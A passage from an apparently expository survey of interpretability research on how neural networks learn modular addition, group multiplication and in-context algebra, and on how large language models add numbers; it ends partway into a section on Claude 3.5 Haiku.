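Nanda and colleagues found this structure with a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. When they applied it to the embeddings, only six frequencies had a noticeable size. The rest of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

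The intermediate values also appeared in the network. The weights from the 512 units to the scores depended almost entirely on ten directions, two for each frequency. Activations along these directions followed cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), which explained more than 90% of the variance. Of the 512 units, 433 also responded mainly to a single frequency.

The researchers then removed each of the five frequencies from the scores in turn, and each removal made the loss much higher. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder seems to have been noise. When they deleted the ten directions from the activations, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

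This evidence avoids most of the problems with alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues identified, because nobody trained a map to make the algorithm fit. Sines and cosines are standard functions, and the ten directions came from the network's weights.

### What happens during grokking

Because they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could also track how the algorithm developed during training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

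For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its loss on both training and unseen pairs stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the memorised solution disappeared, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly fell. The network had therefore gradually built a solution based on the five frequencies before its loss on unseen pairs fell.

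The shrinking comes from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks trained without weight decay or similar regularisation did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a part of the network that memorises and a part that generalises. The generalising part produces higher scores from weights of the same total size, so weight decay favours it.

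In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain where the individual frequencies come from. Each unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. They prove that the frequency with the greatest initial strength and the best-aligned input and output waves grows exponentially faster than the others, until it is the only one left in the unit. Which frequency a unit ends up with therefore depends largely on its random starting weights. They also divide grokking into three stages, but theirs are memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation.

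He and colleagues also explained how crude units can produce clean waves, which was missing from the 2023 account. A single unit gives a noisy signal. But the units that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so most of the errors cancel when the network adds up their contributions. They compare this to a majority vote.

### The pizza algorithm

Attention can multiply two input-dependent numbers, because it multiplies vectors by proportions that also depend on the inputs. To see what happens without this ability, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained some networks with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at equal proportions, which amounts to adding the two embeddings. They used p = 59. Both kinds of network learned the task perfectly, but those with fixed attention seemed to use a different method.

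The pizza algorithm starts with the same points on a circle, but then takes their average. The midpoint of the two points is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre of the circle. The lines for the different answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The sign of the first factor determines which side of the centre a midpoint lies on, and the algorithm needs to ignore this sign.

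Absolute values do that, and ordinary units can compute them easily, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). They can also double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b). The same trick on axes turned by 45 degrees, (|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2, gives approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| sin w(a+b). Step 3 of the clock algorithm then works as before, except that every score carries an extra factor:

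|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

For a = 3 and b = 6 with p = 7, the midpoint at frequency 1 is (−0.14, −0.17), which is 0.22 from the centre. The absolute values turn it into (−0.04, 0.20), which points closer to candidate 2 than to any other. The signal is weak at this frequency, but the factor is 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3. The formula gives a total score of 1.75 for candidate 2 and at most 0.22 for the others.

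The extra factor weakens the algorithm when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and the scores for different answers barely differ. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle in the embeddings. The accuracy of the network with fixed attention dropped to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular values of a − b. With three circles, it was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention was right every time with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy did not depend on a − b. The fixed-attention network's failures can be traced to one step, which suggests that it implements a specific algorithm rather than a collection of heuristics.

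### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort networks automatically. One of them, distance irrelevance, compares how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b to how much it varies over all pairs. It is low for networks that use the pizza algorithm, because their score depends heavily on a − b. It was 0.17 for their example network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

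Gradient symmetricity compares the effect of a small change in a's embedding with the effect of the same change in b's. The pizza algorithm adds the embeddings first, so the two effects should be equal. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The same two networks had gradient symmetricities of 99% and 33%.

The researchers then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, from none to all. Networks switched from pizza to clock fairly sharply as the amount increased. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched, perhaps because extra width helps the ordinary units more than attention. Some networks near the boundary may use a clock at some frequencies and a pizza at others.

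The clock and the pizza are not a complete list of the algorithms these networks learn. Only 34% of their one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed their test for circles. Others had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. These findings may be compatible, because the test was strict, requiring the four largest components of the embeddings to be almost pure waves.

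### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about splitting a large modulus into smaller ones.

Suppose n = 91 = 7 × 13, and we know that the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the answer to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number below 91 that is in both cosets.

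A prime modulus has no smaller factors to group numbers by, but a wave can group them approximately. A wave with 11 cycles over 66 numbers repeats every 6, so it has the same value at all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. If the 11 cycles instead cover 67 numbers, numbers that are 6 apart have nearly the same value. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of numbers around a centre, separated by the step that shifts the wave least. For p = 7 and frequency 3, that step is 2, and the wave is positive only at 5, 0 and 2.

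In their construction, each unit has one frequency f and two shifts, s and t. It adds cos(2πf(a−s)/n) to cos(2πf(b−t)/n) and replaces a negative total with zero. It then contributes to the score of each candidate c in proportion to cos(2πf(c−s−t)/n). So the unit is most active when a is within a few steps of s and b is within a few steps of t, and it then raises the scores of candidates within a few steps of s + t. Units with other shifts respond to other values of a and b. Several candidates score high at any single frequency, but only the correct answer scores high at every frequency.

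### The evidence for a common algorithm

McCracken and colleagues relabelled the numbers so that one step of the relevant size counts as 1, which let them compare units with different frequencies. After relabelling, units from a clock network, a pizza network and a plain network without attention all showed the same single wave. They also replaced first-layer units with fitted waves of this form, which usually left accuracy unchanged across a wide range of training settings. Later layers of transformers also needed a kind of wave that depends directly on a + b. When n was 66, networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies, as expected if cosets are useful for the task.

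The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The right answer scores m, so δ is the margin as a share of that score. An even chance of a 10% margin requires four frequencies when n = 113 and twelve when n is near a million. Nanda and colleagues' network, which added modulo 113, used five. McCracken and colleagues trained clock, pizza and plain networks on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

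Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings are an exception, because they use all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. He and colleagues' networks, for example, used all 11 frequencies for p = 23. Adding either learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

The name is the weaker part of the case, because an approximate coset can be any length. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit with a wave-shaped response satisfies their central theorem because of how they defined approximate cosets. The experiments therefore support the claim that these networks add up contributions from waves at a few frequencies. For a prime modulus there are no remainders to intersect, and the original clock account already described waves reinforcing each other at the right answer. The new results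 are that the same kind of unit appears in several architectures and that the number of frequencies is predictable.

### Is the clock real?

A few months later, largely the same researchers made a stronger claim. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) accept that the clock is possible in theory but write that it "does not occur naturally in practice." They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and re-examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one pizza and one clock.

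They looked at each unit's total input before negative totals become zero. If attention has already added the angles, the totals for one frequency should form a circle. If it has only averaged the points, they should form a disc. The totals formed a disc in both released networks, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. The supposed clock apparently does most of its multiplying in the ordinary units, as a pizza does.

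A design that takes in the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, produced a torus, the surface of a ring. The torus keeps the angles of a and b separate, and the disc is a flattened torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle and differ only in their intermediate shapes.

Some difference between clocks and pizzas remains, however. When they recomputed the two older measures, the values for networks with ordinary and fixed attention overlapped, so neither measure always separated the two. But by their own statistics, the difference in gradient symmetricity is very strong. They also found that attention does a little of the multiplying for some units. Clocks and pizzas look more like variations in degree than two separate algorithms.

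In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, however, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still treat the pizza as a different computation, and report that none of their networks use it. The frequencies, the ten directions and the ablations from the 2023 work have held up well, but its account of step 2 needs revision, both on how the network produces the products and on how much of this is done by attention.

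### The same algorithm at one level and not at another

Much of this disagreement is about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Nanda, Zhong and their respective colleagues used the word for what the network does at each frequency, which makes averaging two points and multiplying their coordinates different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy of collecting votes from several frequencies. In their usage, clocks and pizzas are implementations of the same algorithm, like two versions of a search program that store their lists differently.

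Both usages are reasonable, and they are useful for different predictions. The coarse description predicts how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. Predicting which pairs will fail if someone removes all but one circle also requires knowing whether the scores depend on a − b. The choice should also affect tests of causal abstraction. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the angle of a + b could fit both kinds of network, while one that also has a variable for a − b would fit only the pizza.

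Unlike the conflicting explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for XOR networks, these two descriptions can both be accepted, as long as we say which one we mean.

Sager and colleagues trained networks with 256 units in each of two hidden layers to add modulo 31. After ordinary training, the networks used the equivalent of about 154 first-layer units. When the researchers gave every unit a learning signal of equal size, the number rose to about 254, and test accuracy fell by about two percentage points. They say that both kinds of network run the same algorithm on different circuits, meaning that the units carry it out in different ways. The networks that used more units were more robust to losing units at random. The ordinarily trained networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, mainly by using units that had been idle.

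Under Morrison's learning-speed criterion, that difference would be a reason to say that the two networks run different algorithms. This seems wrong, because idle units play no part in how a network adds.

The frequencies a network uses also vary, even between training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) call this weak universality, meaning that networks share the principles but not the particular features. Their paper, *A Toy Model of Universality*, treats modular addition as one case of a more general algorithm.

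Whether an analyst can see an algorithm can also depend on the choice of mathematical tools. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, and so to have a less interpretable method than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the usual Fourier transform, which suits addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With a transform that orders the numbers by exponent, the same networks show only a few frequencies and turn out to be adding the exponents on a clock.

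## Networks trained on the multiplication tables of groups

The symmetries of an equilateral triangle form a group with six elements: doing nothing, turning the triangle by 120 or 240 degrees, and flipping it over one of three axes. Combining two symmetries means doing one after the other, and the 36 results make up the group's multiplication table. A network can learn this table from examples, just as it can learn the table for addition modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Training networks on groups in which order matters, such as the triangle's, shows whether the clock algorithm is an instance of something more general. It also helps to distinguish a network that represents one model of the group axioms from one that represents the axioms themselves.

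### Representations and characters

A representation ρ of a group assigns an invertible square matrix to each element so that matrix multiplication matches the group operation, meaning ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). If the triangle is centred at the origin, each of its symmetries is a linear map of the plane and has a 2×2 matrix. The matrix for a turn by 120 degrees has rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5), and the matrix for a flip over the horizontal axis has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1).

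The triangle group also has a three-dimensional representation, in which each symmetry permutes the three coordinates as it permutes the corners. Every permutation leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional part along that vector and a two-dimensional part, which is the two-dimensional representation above in other coordinates. A representation that cannot be split is called irreducible. The triangle group has three irreducible representations: the two-dimensional one, the trivial one that assigns 1 to every symmetry, and the sign representation, which assigns 1 to turns and −1 to flips.

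The character of an element is the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix. In the two-dimensional representation, the neutral element (doing nothing) has character 2, each of the two turns has −1, and each of the three flips has 0. In every representation, no element has a higher character than the neutral element.

### The representation account

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use this fact to combine elements of any finite group:

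1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. The output layer gives each candidate c the character of ρ(abc⁻¹) as its score.

If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the neutral element and the score is at its maximum. Suppose a is a turn of the triangle and b is a flip, so ab is also a flip. The correct flip scores 2. The two other flips score −1, because abc⁻¹ is then a turn, and the remaining three candidates score 0. Adding the scores from the sign representation gives 3, 0 and −1, which widens the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. For a clock, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the character is 2 cos w(a+b−c), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

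Their main example was S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network had an embedding for each of the two inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer. The network used two representations, the sign representation and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which comes from permuting five coordinates, just as the triangle's representation comes from permuting three.

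The characters of the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and replacing the scores with this approximation lowered the loss by 70%. The embeddings used only 17 of the 120 dimensions available, which is the total number of entries in a 4 × 4 matrix and a 1 × 1 matrix. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 belonged to the sign representation, and 2 were always off.

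The evidence for step 2 was less direct. In the units for the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, far less than ρ(a) or ρ(b). But the network depended on the ρ(ab) part. Removing it raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability, whereas removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts did no harm. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly by a change of coordinates. This shows that the product is present in the activations, but not that the units computed it by multiplying matrices.

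Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four runs of each of two architectures, and found the same general pattern, but the representations the networks learned varied. In 50 runs on S5, networks most often learned the sign and standard representations, less often a second four-dimensional one and two five-dimensional ones, and never the six-dimensional one. The researchers had expected dimension to determine which representations networks learned, and could not explain why the standard representation was learned so much more often than the other four-dimensional one.

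### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on S5 and on S6 (the rearrangements of six objects) and concluded that it does something else.

Their account starts from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. Among the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, the 24 that leave the card in place 1 unmoved form a subgroup. Its cosets divide all 120 shuffles into five sets of 24, and there are two such divisions. One sorts shuffles by where they send the card in place 1, and the other by which card they bring to place 1. The two differ because the order in which shuffles are combined matters in this group.

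Suppose a is the first shuffle and b the second. Together they move the card in place 1 to place 5 exactly when a moves it to some place k and b moves it from place k to place 5. A unit can test for this by adding two numbers. The number from a is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where a moves the card in place 1. The number from b is the negative of one of these, depending on where the card that b moves to place 5 came from. The sum is zero only if the two places are the same.

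The unit replaces negative totals with zero, so it fails to detect some mismatches, but a second unit with the signs reversed detects them. When either is active, the card has certainly not gone from place 1 to place 5, and the output layer raises the scores of all the shuffles that send it elsewhere. There are 25 combinations of starting place and final place, and knowing whether a card makes each of these moves identifies the shuffle completely. A simpler circuit of the same kind tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even.

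Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For over 99.2% of the hidden units, the unit's input varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than it did overall, and usually it was almost constant within each coset. When they removed the units that did not fit this pattern from the S5 networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128.

They also tested the account by changing the networks. Reversing the sign of what the units receive from one input should prevent matching places from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should not affect accuracy, and it stayed at 100%. Replacing each unit's response with an absolute value should make every unit a perfect detector of mismatches, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

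### What the two accounts disagree about

We cannot tell from the scores which of the two accounts is right. Stander and colleagues argue that the scores follow the character because the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c have in common. For the standard representation, the number of cards that ab and c send to the same place is the number that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is always its character plus one. (For the triangle, doing nothing fixes three corners, a turn fixes none and a flip fixes one, and the corresponding characters are 2, −1 and 0.) Counting agreements therefore ranks the candidates exactly as multiplying matrices and taking the character would.

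The accounts differ about the layers in between. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the embeddings store matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. The representation account does not predict that units respond to cosets, or that absolute values improve the network. The output weights had an average correlation of 81.4% between units for the same coset and about zero between units for different but related subgroups, even though such units often belong to the same representation.

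Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations. The matrices of a representation sometimes permute a finite set of vectors. The three corners of the triangle are such a set, and for the standard representation of S5 there is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each hidden unit has a pair of vectors p and q from the set, and all the units in a circuit share another vector v. The total that reaches the unit is

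v · (ρ(a)⁻¹p − ρ(b)q),

and the unit then adds to the score of each candidate c in proportion to −p · ρ(c)q.

Since ρ(a)⁻¹p is one of the five vectors, the unit can receive only five values from a, which is why it seems to respond to cosets. These values are also sums of entries of ρ(a), which is why the unit seems to belong to a representation. The total is zero when ρ(ab) moves q to p. If the total is positive, the unit most strongly lowers the scores of candidates that move q to p. It works like the card-checking unit, with vectors in place of cards.

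A complete circuit has a unit for every pair of vectors. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other four-dimensional representation, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 units. This difference solves the puzzle about the two representations. Ranking all the representations of S5 by the size of their smallest set gives the order of popularity that Chughtai and colleagues found.

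### Proofs as a test of an explanation

To test explanations more strictly than interventions do, Wu and colleagues turned each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should guarantee nearly the same accuracy with less computation.

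Their explanation greatly reduces the checking needed because an ideal circuit's scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. This makes the circuit equivariant in each input. For example, replacing a with ga gives gc the score that c had. If the circuit is correct for one pair of inputs, it is therefore correct for all of them. The program builds the ideal version of a network, checks it on one pair, and calculates whether the real network is close enough to give the same answers.

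On 100 networks trained on S5, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of these failures occurred because the networks did depart from the explanation, for example by having no unit for some of the pairs p and q. A program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. This is only weak evidence against the account, because a better translation into a program might have succeeded.

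They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing such interventions is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, though failing them can refute it.

The evidence has therefore gone against the matrix multiplication in step 2, as it did against the clock's step 2, but it still supports the claims about representations in the embeddings and scores. The networks do use cosets too, but the original coset account left out how the units fit together. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though the task has just 14,400 possible inputs.

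### A proof that training finds representations

To explain why training finds representations, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend the earlier proof for modular addition to every finite group. They study a network with one hidden layer, whose units square the sum of their inputs, trained on the complete multiplication table in two stages. In the first stage, the outputs are kept small and each unit's weights can change direction but not length. In the second, the directions are frozen and only the scale of each unit changes.

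The weights that connect a unit to one input assign a number to each group element. A Fourier transform for groups rewrites these numbers as a set of coefficient matrices, one for each irreducible representation. He et al. prove that, from almost every random start, all of a unit's coefficients shrink to zero except those for one non-trivial representation and its complex conjugate. Each surviving matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. The surviving matrices are also aligned, meaning the matrix for the output weights is a positive multiple of the product of the matrices for the two inputs. For a clock, the matrices are single complex numbers, and alignment means the angles of the two inputs add up to the angle of the output.

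He and colleagues prove that, in the first stage, training increases a quantity that measures this alignment. Training could in principle stop elsewhere, for example with two representations in one unit, but they show that every such stopping point is either unstable or reachable only from a set of starting weights with probability zero.

When a coefficient has rank one, the unit receives u · ρ(a)v from its first input, for some vectors u and v. Wu and colleagues observed this form. The theorem does not require u to belong to a set that the matrices permute, so it explains the representations but not the cosets.

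The theorem also has more serious limits. It describes training on a simplified loss that is accurate while the outputs are small. Real training stays close to it for any fixed length of time if the outputs start small enough, but the theorem is about where training ends up in the long run. The proof that the second stage drives the loss to zero assumes that the network already ranks the right answer first. He and colleagues prove that assumption only for groups where order doesn't matter and where no representation except the trivial one equals its own conjugate, such as addition modulo an odd number. Even for these groups, the results of combining each input with itself get half the score of the right answer. When the network adds 4 and 9 modulo 15, for instance, 13 scores highest, but 8 (4 + 4) and 3 (9 + 9) each score half as much. In an experiment, the network did reach perfect accuracy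 on a group of 21 elements in which order matters.

Training on the whole table also leaves no unseen pairs, so the proof doesn't cover grokking. And the theory seems to predict different representations from those that Chughtai and colleagues found. In He and colleagues' experiments, units settled more often on representations of higher dimension, which start with a larger share of the random weights. If the same were true in Chughtai and colleagues' runs, the six-dimensional representation of S5 should have been common, but it never appeared. Weight decay and a small hidden layer may explain the difference, since both should favour circuits that need few units.

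### Holding a group without holding the axioms

A functor F from the one-object category of a group to the category of vector spaces and linear maps sends the object to a vector space V and each element g to a linear map F(g) from V to itself. It sends the neutral element e to the identity map and satisfies F(gh) = F(g)F(h). Each F(g) is therefore invertible, because F(g)F(g⁻¹) = F(e). If V has finite dimension, choosing coordinates turns these maps into matrices that form a representation, and every representation defines such a functor.

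Lawvere also describes models as functors, but his functors start from a different category. His category for the theory of groups has arrows for combining, for inverting and for the neutral element, but none for any other element. The one-object category for S5 has 120 arrows, which compose according to the multiplication table of S5. A network that has learned a representation of S5 has learned about this one table, and since S5 is a model of the group axioms, the network holds a model.

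The network need not encode the group axioms. For example, a network that uses representations relies on associativity but doesn't need a separate part to encode it, because matrix multiplication is always associative. If a table breaks associativity, matrix multiplication cannot reproduce it with a different matrix for each element.

These experiments also could not have detected the axioms even if the networks contained them. Chughtai and colleagues trained a new network for each of their seven groups, and its embeddings had one entry for each element of that group. Such a network cannot be tested on another group without first retraining part of it.

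### Algebra with letters that change meaning

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a single four-layer transformer on many groups. Each training sequence consisted of 200 facts such as "kb = i", written with 16 letters. Every sequence assigned the letters afresh to the elements of one or more groups, so k could be the neutral element in one sequence and a flip in the next. The embeddings therefore couldn't store what a letter stood for. The training groups were the clocks with 3 to 10 hours and the symmetries of the triangle, the square and the pentagon.

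Copying is enough for much of the task, because about 90% of the questions at the end of a full sequence have already appeared, with the two elements in the same or reverse order. Todd and colleagues therefore tested questions for which neither version had appeared. The network was still almost perfect, and it did nearly as well on groups of eight elements that were not in its training data. It did fairly well on semigroups, which are associative but may lack a neutral element and inverses, and worse on quasigroups, where cancellation works but associativity may fail. Its accuracy collapsed on arbitrary tables, where the other entries provide no information about a missing one.

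To find out which rules the network uses, the researchers wrote 400 sequences for each rule, each containing the facts needed for that rule.

| Rule | Accuracy with 50 facts | Accuracy with 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Copy the fact in reverse order | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Recognise the neutral element | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Eliminate answers by cancellation | 97.0% | 92.0% |
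| Chain facts by associativity | 60.2% | 56.5% |

Elimination works as in a sudoku. Suppose the hours on a three-hour clock are labelled k, m and n, and the training data include kk = m and kn = k. Combining k with different elements must give different results, so km cannot be m or k and must be n.

The researchers traced these rules to parts of the network. A single attention head does most of the copying. It also copies false facts that the researchers insert, as well as reversed facts in groups where order matters, which may lead to a wrong answer. For questions that involve the neutral element, one head raises the scores of both letters in the question and another lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts show to be neutral. For elimination, the researchers trained a linear map to find a 16-dimensional subspace of the activations representing the set of letters in the same group.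 Swapping this subspace's contents between sequences changed the answer as predicted in 99.8% of cases. Sutter and colleagues' doubts about trained maps apply to this result, though separate probes could also identify the group's letters from the same subspace.

Todd and colleagues do not report any of the wave-like representations that networks learn for a fixed table. Their network learned the rules in a regular order during training. It first learned which letters belong together, then copying, then the neutral element and elimination at about the same time, and associativity last.

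This is much closer to the axioms than anything in the S5 networks. The rule for the neutral element is an axiom, cancellation follows from the axioms, and the network applies both to groups it has never seen. But it handles associativity worst of the axioms, and some of its successes there may come from elimination, which can narrow the choice without settling it. A loop is a structure with cancellation and a neutral element, but not necessarily associativity. The rules that the network applies reliably are roughly the theory of loops, together with the heuristic that order doesn't matter, which is not part of the theory of groups.

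The poorer results on quasigroups may mean that the network uses associativity to some extent, or they may arise only because most quasigroups have no neutral element and few are commutative. Testing the network on loops that are commutative but not associative would help decide between these explanations.

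## Addition in large language models

Large language models are transformers that learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. Many of them learn to add without being trained on addition as a separate task. Researchers disagree about whether they learn anything as orderly as the clock algorithm.

Most of the work concerns the simplest case, in which the network answers a sum such as 36 + 59 immediately, in a single token. The open networks that researchers chose for these studies also represent each number up to a few hundred as one token, so they never receive 36 as a 3 and a 6, the separate digits that column addition starts from.

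### Units that respond to numerical patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). To find which parts of a model affect its answer, they replaced each part's activations with those from a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. MLP neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position.

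Six attention heads and the MLP layers were enough for addition. Holding every part of the network at its average activation lowered the score of the right answer. When only the parts outside this circuit were held at their averages, the network kept 97% of the difference between its full score and that lowered score. In the later MLP layers, only about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were needed.

The researchers then plotted each unit's activation for every pair of numbers. Many units responded to a recognisable pattern, such as an even first number, a result that ends in a certain digit, or two equal numbers. One unit responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one pattern. It counted a match if at least 60%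 of a unit's strongest inputs fitted the pattern.

On this account, 36 + 59 might activate one unit for sums from 90 to 99 and another for sums that end in 5. The first unit raises the scores of the ten numbers in that range, and the second raises the scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on. Only 95 gets both increases, and the combined effect of many such units gives it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules seem unrelated and none of them computes the sum.

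Deleting all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems matching that pattern from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other problems, so the units clearly matter. But the 97% figure shows only that the circuit contains most of the computation, not how well the pattern labels describe it. A unit can receive its label even if it departs from the pattern quite often.

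### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines GPT-J, the same Pythia network and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

A Fourier transform of GPT-J's early activations showed strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added to these a wave with period 100 and a straight line along which numbers increase. They call the combined structure a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a line makes a helix. They describe each number a by nine values: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

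"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the networks add by the clock algorithm, which adds the two numbers' angles on each circle. Take 36 + 59. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum, 342, is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a small error could change the answer, but they are much further apart on the circles with shorter periods. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles and differ only in their position on the line.

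If the four circles counted equally in the clock algorithm's scores, 95 would score 4, while 94 and 96 would score about 1.1. The next-highest scores would be 3.8, for 85 and 105. Small errors in the scores are therefore more likely to shift the answer by ten than to change its last digit.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and inserted activations for the first number in a different sum. The real activations raised the score of the different sum's answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Activations rebuilt from the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and those from a fit using powers of the number instead of waves raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal role. This control is reassuring because alignment maps have matched algorithms to untrained networks.

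In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The network still completed 80% of the problems with 1% of its units active and the rest held at their averages. When fitted waves replaced the real inputs to those active units, performance was about 75% of what it had been, so a good part of what even these units do remains unexplained.

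Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm, but later work on small networks had to revise the account of that same step. Their evidence is much better for what the network represents before and after the addition than for how it computes the sum. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 than in the other two networks.

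### A path for size and a path for the last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same kind of sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained 30 million "features" to replace the network's ordinary units, with only a few features active at a time. They could then graph how the features influence one another for a single prompt, and check parts of the graph by changing the features in the original network.

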